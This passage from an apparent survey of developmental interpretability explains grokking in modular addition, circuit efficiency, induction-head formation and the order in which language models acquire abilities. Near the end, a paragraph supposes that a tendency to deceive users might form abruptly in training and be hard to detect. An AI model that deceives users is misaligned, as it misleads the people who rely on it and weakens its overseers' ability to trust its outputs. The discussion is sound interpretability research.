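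### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out how it did the addition. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with strong weight decay. They updated the weights once per epoch, or pass through the training set.

The network treats numbers as angles. For a chosen frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding 113 brings the angle back to where it started, just as modular addition requires. The computation has three steps:

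1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these together to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle. With $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, one of the identities they use is
$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, or logit, based on $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

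For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k = 1$, each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The correct answer, 2, has a score of 1. Its neighbors, 1 and 3, each have a score of 0.62, and the other candidates have negative scores.

With 113 candidates, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network used five key frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of them from its outputs, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the network's other remaining computations were slightly harmful. Networks trained from other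 random seeds learned the same algorithm with different frequencies.

### Progress measures and the three phases

A progress measure is a quantity that changes gradually as a mechanism forms and starts to move before the behavior does. Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two such measures and applied them throughout training:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the outputs. It falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to do the task alone.
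- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are missing. It is low while the network can still answer those examples from memory.

Together with the test loss, they divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
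| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing a memorized solution to the training examples with a general one, while its training and test losses stayed flat. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorized solution had until then hampered the general one on unseen pairs.

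The measures showed that a change was under way but didn't show when the jump would come. Nanda and colleagues had no theory of how far restricted loss must fall before test performance improves. In their five runs with different seeds, memorization always ended around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

### Tracking a circuit requires decoding it

Both measures require a list of the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They then applied the measures to earlier stages of training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that this is the usual order of work, and that nearly all evidence of internal changes preceding changes in behavior is retrospective in this way.

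Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that computes excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the highest value. A researcher could use it while a new network trains, because it doesn't require knowing how that particular run will end. But a researcher would only think to measure frequencies after decoding a network that used them.

Modular multiplication shows what can go wrong without that knowledge. Earlier analyses found the networks using all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of coordinates. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1. With the numbers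 reordered by these powers, the network's embedding used only a few frequencies and its algorithm became readable. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had already reported a practical consequence, which was that one of its two measures of frequency structure was useful for addition and the other for multiplication.

By the end of training, cleanup has removed most of the memorized solution. Only the earlier stages of training show that the network once relied on it, that the general circuit was growing long before the jump, and that the jump depended on removing the memorized solution as well as building the general circuit. This is good evidence that tracking explains how a model developed, but weaker evidence that it improves predictions of what the finished model will do, because researchers could already identify the algorithm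 from the final weights.

### Circuit efficiency and ungrokking

Why would a network abandon a solution that already fits its training data? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training with weight decay minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the parameter norm, the overall size of the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by increasing its logits, which makes its answers more confident. That usually takes larger weights, which the second term penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit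 and weakening an inefficient one, even if both answer every training example correctly.

On this account, grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two hard-coded lookup tables. Test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell without delay when they let both tables develop equally fast.

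Efficiency should also depend on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights to store more examples, while a general rule covers new examples without larger weights, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data that the trigonometric circuit produced nearly all of the output. The weight norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed level in the others.

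The theory also predicted that grokking could reverse. If a network that has learned the general rule continues training on too small a subset of the same data, memorization becomes the more efficient solution again. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table and then on subsets of various sizes. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, even though the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples. This threshold was almost the same regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory had predicted. They called the drop in accuracy ungrokking and reproduced it on several other tasks.

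Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. This is weaker support, since the theory allowed such mixtures but didn't require them.

Ungrokking matters for steering because it shows that a well-formed circuit can depend on continued training on the data that support it. Later training could remove a desirable circuit by leaving out those examples, so forming the circuit early does not guarantee that the final model will have it.

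### What sets the length of the delay

Circuit efficiency concerns which solution wins, and several papers from 2026 deal with how long the change takes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of weight decay, and the two $V$ terms measure the size of the weights after memorization and after grokking. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to grok from 12,700 steps to 2,100. After adjustment for both factors in the formula, the delay should have been constant, but it still fell by about 30%. The formula therefore captures most of the effect. It also applies only within limits: none of the ten runs grokked at $\lambda = 0.01$, and only three did at $\lambda = 2$.

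*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) explains the slowness exactly for linear models. Once such a model fits its training data, its weights can still move in some directions without changing any training prediction. Only weight decay moves them in those directions, and it does so gradually. The delay Kim measured in modular addition followed the predicted scaling.

Changing weight decay affects more than the weight norm, so *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a more direct test that held the norm at chosen values during training. When the norm was held above the level at which networks normally grok, they generalized later, and over a limited range the delay grew exponentially with the norm. But this effect appeared only in settings where a single norm controls the scale of the network's outputs.

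Shrinking weights cannot be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues also produced grokking by replacing weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked without weight decay and ended with larger norms than they started with, and presents this as a refutation of circuit efficiency. The result shows that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a net decrease in norm. But it doesn't settle which circuit is more efficient, because that depends on the weight norm each circuit needs to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues had acknowledged that grokking without weight decay made their explanation incomplete, and suggested that gradient descent itself may favor the general circuit in some other way.

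Grokking can occur without a circuit forming. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression, which has no attention heads or MLP layers that could form a circuit. A late improvement in test accuracy is a reason to look inside a network, but what researchers find may be specific to the task.

### Grokking in language model training

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorize a fixed set of examples and generalize later. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on three other small tasks when the networks received fresh examples at every step. Learning could still be abrupt, but training and test loss fell together. Grokking appeared when they restricted the networks to a few hundred examples.

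Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for something similar in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They had to redefine memorization and generalization. A training text counted as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low, and generalization meant accuracy on benchmark questions after light fine-tuning. They found no single delayed jump across the model, but they did find what they called local grokking. When they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the texts had leveled off.

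The evidence is suggestive of a delay but weak for a jump. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise around that point. "Memorized" is also imprecise here, because the loss on a text could level off before the model had trained on it.

Their internal measurements of OLMoE are more interesting. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of each layer's many subnetworks, called experts. As in modular addition, the model kept changing internally after its loss on a text had leveled off. The routes taken by different texts continued to grow more alike, and this correlated with benchmark performance. But nobody has decoded what the shared routes compute, so they can't play the role that restricted loss plays for a known circuit. Barez and colleagues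 conclude that no study has yet shown that grokking's quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining.

### Jumps produced by the metric

Some apparent jumps can be explained away without looking inside the model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring often creates the apparent jump. Suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$. The chance of a fully correct answer is then $p^5$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $5(1-p)$.

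| Chance of each token being right | Fully correct answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The middle column looks like a sudden new ability, although the model improves by the same amount in every row. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jumps became smooth curves when they counted wrong tokens, and with more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in an existing list for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from a single training run.

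Some jumps still appear when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates checkpoints on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions and reports that performance began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. This was true for accuracy, the probability of the right option, and the Brier score, a continuous measure of error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used themselves. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that runs with different seeds still split into distinct clusters on a continuous error score.

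The sudden jump in grokking isn't created by scoring, since Nanda and colleagues saw it in test loss, which is continuous. But the circuit behind the drop in loss had been growing for thousands of epochs. Researchers can use a continuous metric to rule out a jump created by scoring, but they still have to measure the circuit itself to learn when it formed.

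## The induction circuit in small language models

The induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, is the best-studied circuit in models trained on ordinary text. Researchers can measure it at any checkpoint, and it forms in models small enough to train many times, so they have been able to experiment on its formation as well as observe it.

### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues trained transformers with one to six layers on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code, saving each model every 50 steps. They also examined models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they measured in-context learning, which they defined as how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text. They scored it as the difference between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the loss on the 500th.

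In models with more than one layer, the score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a short window early in training and then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The window ran from roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models and from 2.5 to 5 billion in the large ones. The training loss curve had a visible bump in the same window, the only time in the run when the loss temporarily fell faster.

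Olsson and colleagues gave each attention head a prefix-matching score. In a repeated random sequence, this is the average share of the head's attention that goes to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Some heads' scores rose sharply in the same training window. One-layer models had no such heads, showed no bump in training loss and developed little in-context learning.

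The training schedule probably didn't cause the bump. The learning rate increased until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window in the small models, but the one-layer models followed the same schedule without a bump. Models trained only on books went through the same transition. A common cause is harder to rule out. A model might be learning at this point to pass information between layers in general, which would allow induction heads and several other mechanisms to form together.

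### Moving the transition

Olsson and colleagues' test for causation was to change the architecture so that induction heads were easier to form. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. For induction, the key at B's position has to contain information about A, the token before it. In a standard transformer, only a head in an earlier layer can put that information there. The modified "smeared key" models mix each key with the one before it:

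$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A head can now find the token after A without relying on another layer.

With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, which they otherwise didn't, and two-layer models went through it earlier than unmodified models trained in the same way. The common-cause explanation, a general ability to combine attention layers, can't account for the one-layer models' improvement because they have only one attention layer.

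Ablations of the finished small models also linked induction heads to in-context learning. In attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for models with MLP layers, because in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their largest models. They concluded that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but acknowledged that large models may have other mechanisms.

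A constant score after the transition doesn't prove that the mechanism stayed the same. The loss on the 50th token keeps falling during training, so maintaining a gap of 0.4 nats may require new mechanisms.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

The smeared-key experiment moved the transition but didn't explain why it is abrupt. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* with a method they called clamping. From the first training step onward, they replaced part of a network's internal activity with the values a perfect version of that part would produce, and let the rest of the network learn. If the plateau before the transition disappears, the clamped part had been delaying the others.

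A two-layer network learned from pictures of handwritten characters instead of text. Each sequence contained two characters, each followed by its label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the network had to give. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't memorize them. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

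For the clamping experiments, they used a version of the network with a single induction head:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Nearly the same |
| Attending to the previous token and copying it forward | Matching, copying the label | Sharper transition, about 75,000 steps |
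| Copying the label | Previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step, copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token step, matching | Copying the label | Smooth decline |

The circuit therefore has three parts that must develop together: one carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the current token against it, and one copies the answer to the output. Each part develops smoothly, or nearly so, when the other two already work. The plateau occurs because no part helps much without the others, as with the two multiplied weights in a deep linear network.

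Singh and colleagues found that copying, which earlier researchers had mostly treated as easy, can be the bottleneck. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and adding more possible labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the transition, so the loss curve alone would not have revealed which part was responsible. Attention to the previous token is a common progress measure for this circuit, but giving the model perfect previous-token attention barely changed the loss curve, so a measure can track a circuit's formation without being what delays it.

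*What needs to go right for an induction head?* also shows how ablation can mislead. All eight heads in the second layer of the full network became induction heads to some degree, and removing any one of them had little effect. Accuracy was about 98% both without the strongest head and with the strongest head alone. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with just one working head in that layer, every head could learn the task, but more slowly. The extra heads sped up learning even though they weren't necessary, so an experimenter who removed heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that most of them did nothing.

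Theorists have reached a similar three-part division. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer on a related task. They proved that training from zero weights can move the network in only 19 directions, however many weights it has. In their experiments, only three of those directions grew large. One made each label attend to the item before it, one made the final item attend to the matching label, and one sent that label to the output. Removing the other 16 directions slightly sped up learning. They also proved that when only these three directions can change, the directions always emerge in the same order. This account of how a circuit forms is complete, but it covers only training without random starting weights or random batches, so it doesn't establish whether the order would survive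 a disturbance.

### In-context learning can fade

The mechanism doesn't always last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on synthetic data that the models could predict either by using the context or by storing the answers in their weights. In-context learning appeared first and was later replaced by stored answers, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets, and the result helped prompt the clamping study.

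The networks in the clamping study had no such alternative, because their labels were random. The language models that Olsson and colleagues trained kept their in-context learning score to the end of the run, possibly because much ordinary text is new to a model and can't be predicted from memory. Fading seems to depend on whether the data allow a competing solution that eventually does better. Where the circuit fades, as with ungrokking, a researcher who stopped looking once it had formed would describe a mechanism that the finished model no longer uses, and couldn't detect the change from the falling loss.

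### Five stages in a 3-million-parameter model

These experiments started from a known circuit. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried to divide training into stages without using that knowledge. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps. Throughout training, they estimated the model's LLC, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. They marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly leveled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

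| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed in the first layer |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer, and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | They found no significant change |

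The model learned simple statistics before the general rule. By the end of LM1, its predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best match to token-pair frequencies. This two-layer model's progression during a single training run resembles one that Olsson and colleagues had seen across finished models of increasing depth, where a model with no attention layers learns token pairs and a one-layer model learns slightly longer patterns.

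The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose during LM2, meaning that second-layer heads started reading from the part of the residual stream where first-layer heads write. Later work on the same model found that this connection strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, while most of the change in prefix matching came after step 8,500. Researchers in developmental interpretability hope to find early signals like this. In this case, the researchers knew which connections mattered because they had seen the finished circuit. Not knowing this in advance would be a minor obstacle in a model this small, since eight heads per layer give only 64 pairs to track.

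The LLC fell during LM3, when the first half of the circuit was forming, so the model became simpler by this measure. Hoogland and colleagues point out that existing theory doesn't account for this. Deep linear networks learn progressively more complex solutions, and the standard examples of Bayesian phase transitions also involve a rising LLC. Free energy can fall if the LLC drops while the loss stays the same, but nobody has worked out which mechanism in the model became simpler.

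Other seeds produced similar stages, although Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that models with other architectures or data would develop in the same way. Dividing the run into stages required no knowledge of induction, but writing the descriptions in the table did, because they came from measures of token statistics, attention patterns and in-context learning that earlier work had suggested. The researchers found nothing in LM5, which covers about two thirds of the run, but they may have had no measure for what was changing.

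### How individual heads specialize

A single LLC for the whole model can't show which heads are changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured an LLC for each head by letting only that head's weights vary. They also computed LLCs on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the training data, to measure how tightly that text constrains the weights.

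In the same 3-million-parameter model, the heads' curves started out alike and then separated. The researchers grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the functions they had independently identified for the heads. Previous-token heads formed one group and induction heads another. The rest mostly memorized multigrams (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps). In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams had higher LLCs than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching.

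The model had two induction heads whose LLCs were almost equal at the end of training, but one head's was much higher when measured on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code, and ablation supported the prediction. Removing it did the most damage on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while removing the other did the most damage on natural language. Both measurements can be made on the final checkpoint, so this finding didn't depend on the model's training history.

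The training history mattered more for a group of first-layer heads whose role changed. Until about the end of LM3, heads in both layers memorized simple multigrams independently. First-layer heads then began to lose some of these multigrams and to supply information to second-layer heads, which took on more complex patterns such as nested brackets. At step 8,500, removing one of these first-layer heads damaged the prediction of one set of multigrams. By the end of training, removing it mainly damaged bracket matching. Examining only the last checkpoint would reveal the head's final role but not the change, and a label based on step 8,500 would have been wrong by step 50,000.

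LLC estimates are open to the usual doubts, so Wang and colleagues rely only on which head's estimate is higher. Their conclusions about individual heads are convincing because of the ablations.

### A developmental map of the model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped the development of the same model using susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small change in the training data. They calculated one susceptibility per attention head for each token in its context. The model has 16 heads, so each token became a point in a 16-dimensional space. They then plotted these points at four checkpoints using UMAP, a standard method for reducing the number of dimensions while keeping similar points close together.

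The result was a long, thin shape, and a token's position along its length depended mostly on whether the heads as a whole supported or suppressed that token. This direction accounted for 99% of the variation at step 900 and 95% at the end. During LM4 the shape thickened as tokens that complete a repeated pair moved to one side. This second direction's share of those tokens' variation rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. The induction circuit caused this thickening because its heads supported these tokens while most other heads suppressed them.

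The map also showed an unexpected cluster of spaces and line breaks, which had split off from the main body by step 9,000. It later rejoined to form what the researchers called the "spacing fin". Its tokens were spaces that followed other spaces, and those farther out in the fin had more spaces before them on average, in some cases hundreds. This suggests that the model distinguishes spaces by roughly how many come before them. The fin was still joining another part of the body after step 17,500, during the stage in which Hoogland and colleagues had found nothing.

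Finding the spacing fin is a better test of unsupervised tracking than rediscovering induction, since nobody had told the researchers to look for spacing. But they haven't found the mechanism behind the fin or shown by ablation that the model depends on it. The model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces many separate space tokens, which probably makes the fin more prominent. UMAP can also distort distances, so Wang and colleagues relied only on large features of the map.

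Maps from four seeds looked very similar, with the same kinds of tokens in the same regions. In terms of canalization, the overall organization was stable, but different heads filled the roles in each model. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports the same variation in head roles in models with 144 heads. Across three ordinary runs, 12 heads became induction heads, and no two runs had one in the same position. When three runs instead started from the weights of a model already trained on English, induction heads appeared in only four positions, three of which were common to all runs. Which heads become induction heads is therefore initially a matter of chance, but earlier training can largely determine it.

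### Predicting when the circuit forms

If the circuit forms reliably, researchers may be able to predict when. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, collected 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained most of these themselves, varying the batch size $B$ (the number of text sequences per training step) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of its highest prefix-matching score. They took the first bend, where the rapid rise begins, as the emergence point. The number of training tokens at that point was approximately

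$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Dividing by $BC$, the number of tokens per step, gives the number of steps. The largest models in the study came from the Pythia family, which trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048. For these,

$$\ln N = 13.26 + 0.63 \ln 1{,}024 + 0.38 \ln 2{,}048 \approx 20.52$$

so $N$ is about 820 million tokens. The same calculation for smaller settings gives very different answers:

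| Batch size | Context size | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Doubling the batch size makes the circuit form about 23% earlier measured in steps but 55% later measured in tokens. This affects the choice of checkpoints, so in the last row, a researcher whose first checkpoint was at step 1,000 would miss the transition entirely.

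Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of .986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the number of tokens per step, which varied enormously between models. The formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of steps for models left out of the fit, which is a harder test. In six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds, the standard deviation of the emergence step was between about 2% and 16%. The timing is thus much more stable across seeds than the positions of the heads.

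Model size had no detectable effect. The evidence is good up to 350 million parameters. Above that, it comes from Pythia models that all used the same batch and context sizes.

The formula also doesn't transfer perfectly to other training setups. Olsson and colleagues' small models processed about a million tokens per step in contexts of 8,192. The formula predicts emergence at around 0.4 billion tokens for this setup, but they observed the transition at 1 to 3 billion. Their contexts were four times longer than any used to fit the formula, they raised the learning rate much more gradually, and they measured the whole transition rather than its start. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but the constant evidently depends on more than batch and context size.

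Muşat and colleagues proved that in their task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, whereas in the formula, longer contexts reduce the number of steps. A difference between the tasks could explain this. Their network learns only from its answer at the end of each sequence, so a longer context just adds more wrong positions to attend to. In ordinary text, a longer context also supplies more tokens to learn from and more repeated pairs.

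A model that forms the induction circuit in fewer steps can still end with a higher loss. Aoyama and colleagues trained each of their own models on a billion tokens. At a context size of 1,024, larger batches made the circuit form after fewer steps, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. They left open whether models that form the circuit early behave differently at the end of training from those that form it late.

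### Repetition decides whether it forms at all

With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the circuit never formed. Over 95% of stretches of text this short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so induction would give a model almost no benefit. Aoyama and colleagues tested this explanation by generating text with controlled levels of two properties, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. Two of these four are followed by the same token as before (A by B, and E by F), so reliability is 0.5.

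They trained 60 models on different combinations of frequency and reliability and found a fairly clear boundary. At a frequency of 0.1, the circuit formed when reliability was 0.3 or higher. At a reliability of 0.1, it didn't form at any frequency. In their fitted model, reliability, or how often copying the earlier successor gives the right answer, mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced the circuit.

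Repetition was necessary but not sufficient for the induction circuit to form. When each token in the generated text was independent of the one before it, no head scored highly on prefix matching, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed partial signs of induction in some of these models. When frequency and reliability were close to the boundary for forming the circuit, other properties of the text determined whether it formed. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, it formed only when the text also had the skewed word frequencies of natural language and groups of tokens that behaved alike.

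In natural text, reducing the share of passages with repeated pairs slowed the rise in prefix matching but didn't significantly change when it began. Batch size and context size determine when the circuit starts to form, and repetition determines how strongly it develops, if at all. These factors are known before training starts, so induction is unusually predictable, and engineers can influence it through the data.

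### From induction to safety-relevant behavior

Olsson and colleagues suggested that the transition matters for safety because undesirable behavior might also appear abruptly. Induction shows that a language model can acquire a general algorithm in a small part of its training. Researchers have also shown what causes this in small models and, in the simplest ones, the complete mechanism. But induction is especially easy to study because it helps with so many tokens that it shows up in the average loss, and because researchers can test for it with random tokens. A tendency to deceive users, for instance, would affect far fewer predictions in pretraining and has no comparably simple test. None of these small-model studies examined whether such a tendency forms through its own circuit or whether it forms abruptly.

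Interventions can affect induction heads less uniformly in larger models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, compares interventions in two Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, heads mostly changed in the same direction, whereas in the 160-million-parameter model, some grew stronger as others weakened. Blocking a mechanism in one place may therefore encourage it elsewhere. Early heads can also have a lasting influence. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) follows a 3-billion-parameter model that was enlarged during training by duplicating layers. Its twelve strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer network.

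The small-model result closest to a safety problem comes from a second network in Hoogland and colleagues' study. By step 40,000, this transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had learned to infer a linear relation from examples in its context. Over the next 280,000 steps, it continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, as many weights in its normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream, shrank to zero. The LLC fell sharply in these stages, which signaled a change in the network, but only a test on out-of-distribution inputs revealed that it was becoming less robust.

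## The order in which abilities and circuits appear in open language models

Researchers can train a small model dozens of times and alter each run. Pretraining a model with a billion parameters or more is usually too expensive for that, so most studies at this scale use checkpoints that developers released from a single finished run. Researchers can use these to test whether abilities and circuits appear in a regular order in realistic models, but they can observe the model only at the points in training that the developers saved.

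### Which checkpoints exist

Each model in the Pythia family has 154 checkpoints. Eleven come from the first 512 steps, starting with the untrained model and then doubling the step number each time from step 1. The other 143 come every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. The first checkpoints of some other models come much later:

| Model | First checkpoint after training begins | Share of training completed |
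|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2 million tokens | 0.0007% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens | 0.07% |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 0.4% |
| Apertus-8B | 210 billion tokens | 1.4% |

The induction circuit should start forming in Pythia at about 0.8 billion tokens, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available family with checkpoints early enough to study this transition, and thought OLMo's first checkpoint probably came after it. Researchers also tend to skip available checkpoints. Ji and colleagues measured Pythia-1B's bracket circuit at all 154 checkpoints, but some of the broadest comparisons use only 10 to 20 per model, too few to show the order of events that happen close together.

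### The order of abilities

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models from four families acquire abilities in the same order. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and differed in their training data. The study used 91 short tasks with exact answers. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composites that chained simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The study tested checkpoints from each training run roughly every 20 billion tokens, up to one trillion, and defined a task's emergence point as the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%.

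Copying came first in every family, along with working out whom a pronoun refers to in easy sentences. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, followed by grammatical forms such as plurals, and then by translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Arithmetic with several steps and harder reasoning came last, if at all. The average rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned these abilities was .81 across the 45 pairs. The lowest, .64, was between a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia.

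The agreement depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to .53, and for some pairs it was below .1. They attribute the drop to the relative threshold, because a model that never gets more than 10% of answers right passes it at 5%, when it still can't usefully do the task.

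This defense is reasonable, but fixed thresholds have a weakness too. If every model levels off at 82% on a task, they will all reach 80% late, even if they learned most of the task early. Tasks that a model never learned also shared last place in its ranking, so two models' rankings could agree partly because the models failed at the same tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that tasks become usable in a similar order, but weaker evidence that models begin learning them in that order. Liu and colleagues suggest that passing a fixed threshold may correspond to a circuit forming for the task, but they didn't look for the circuits.

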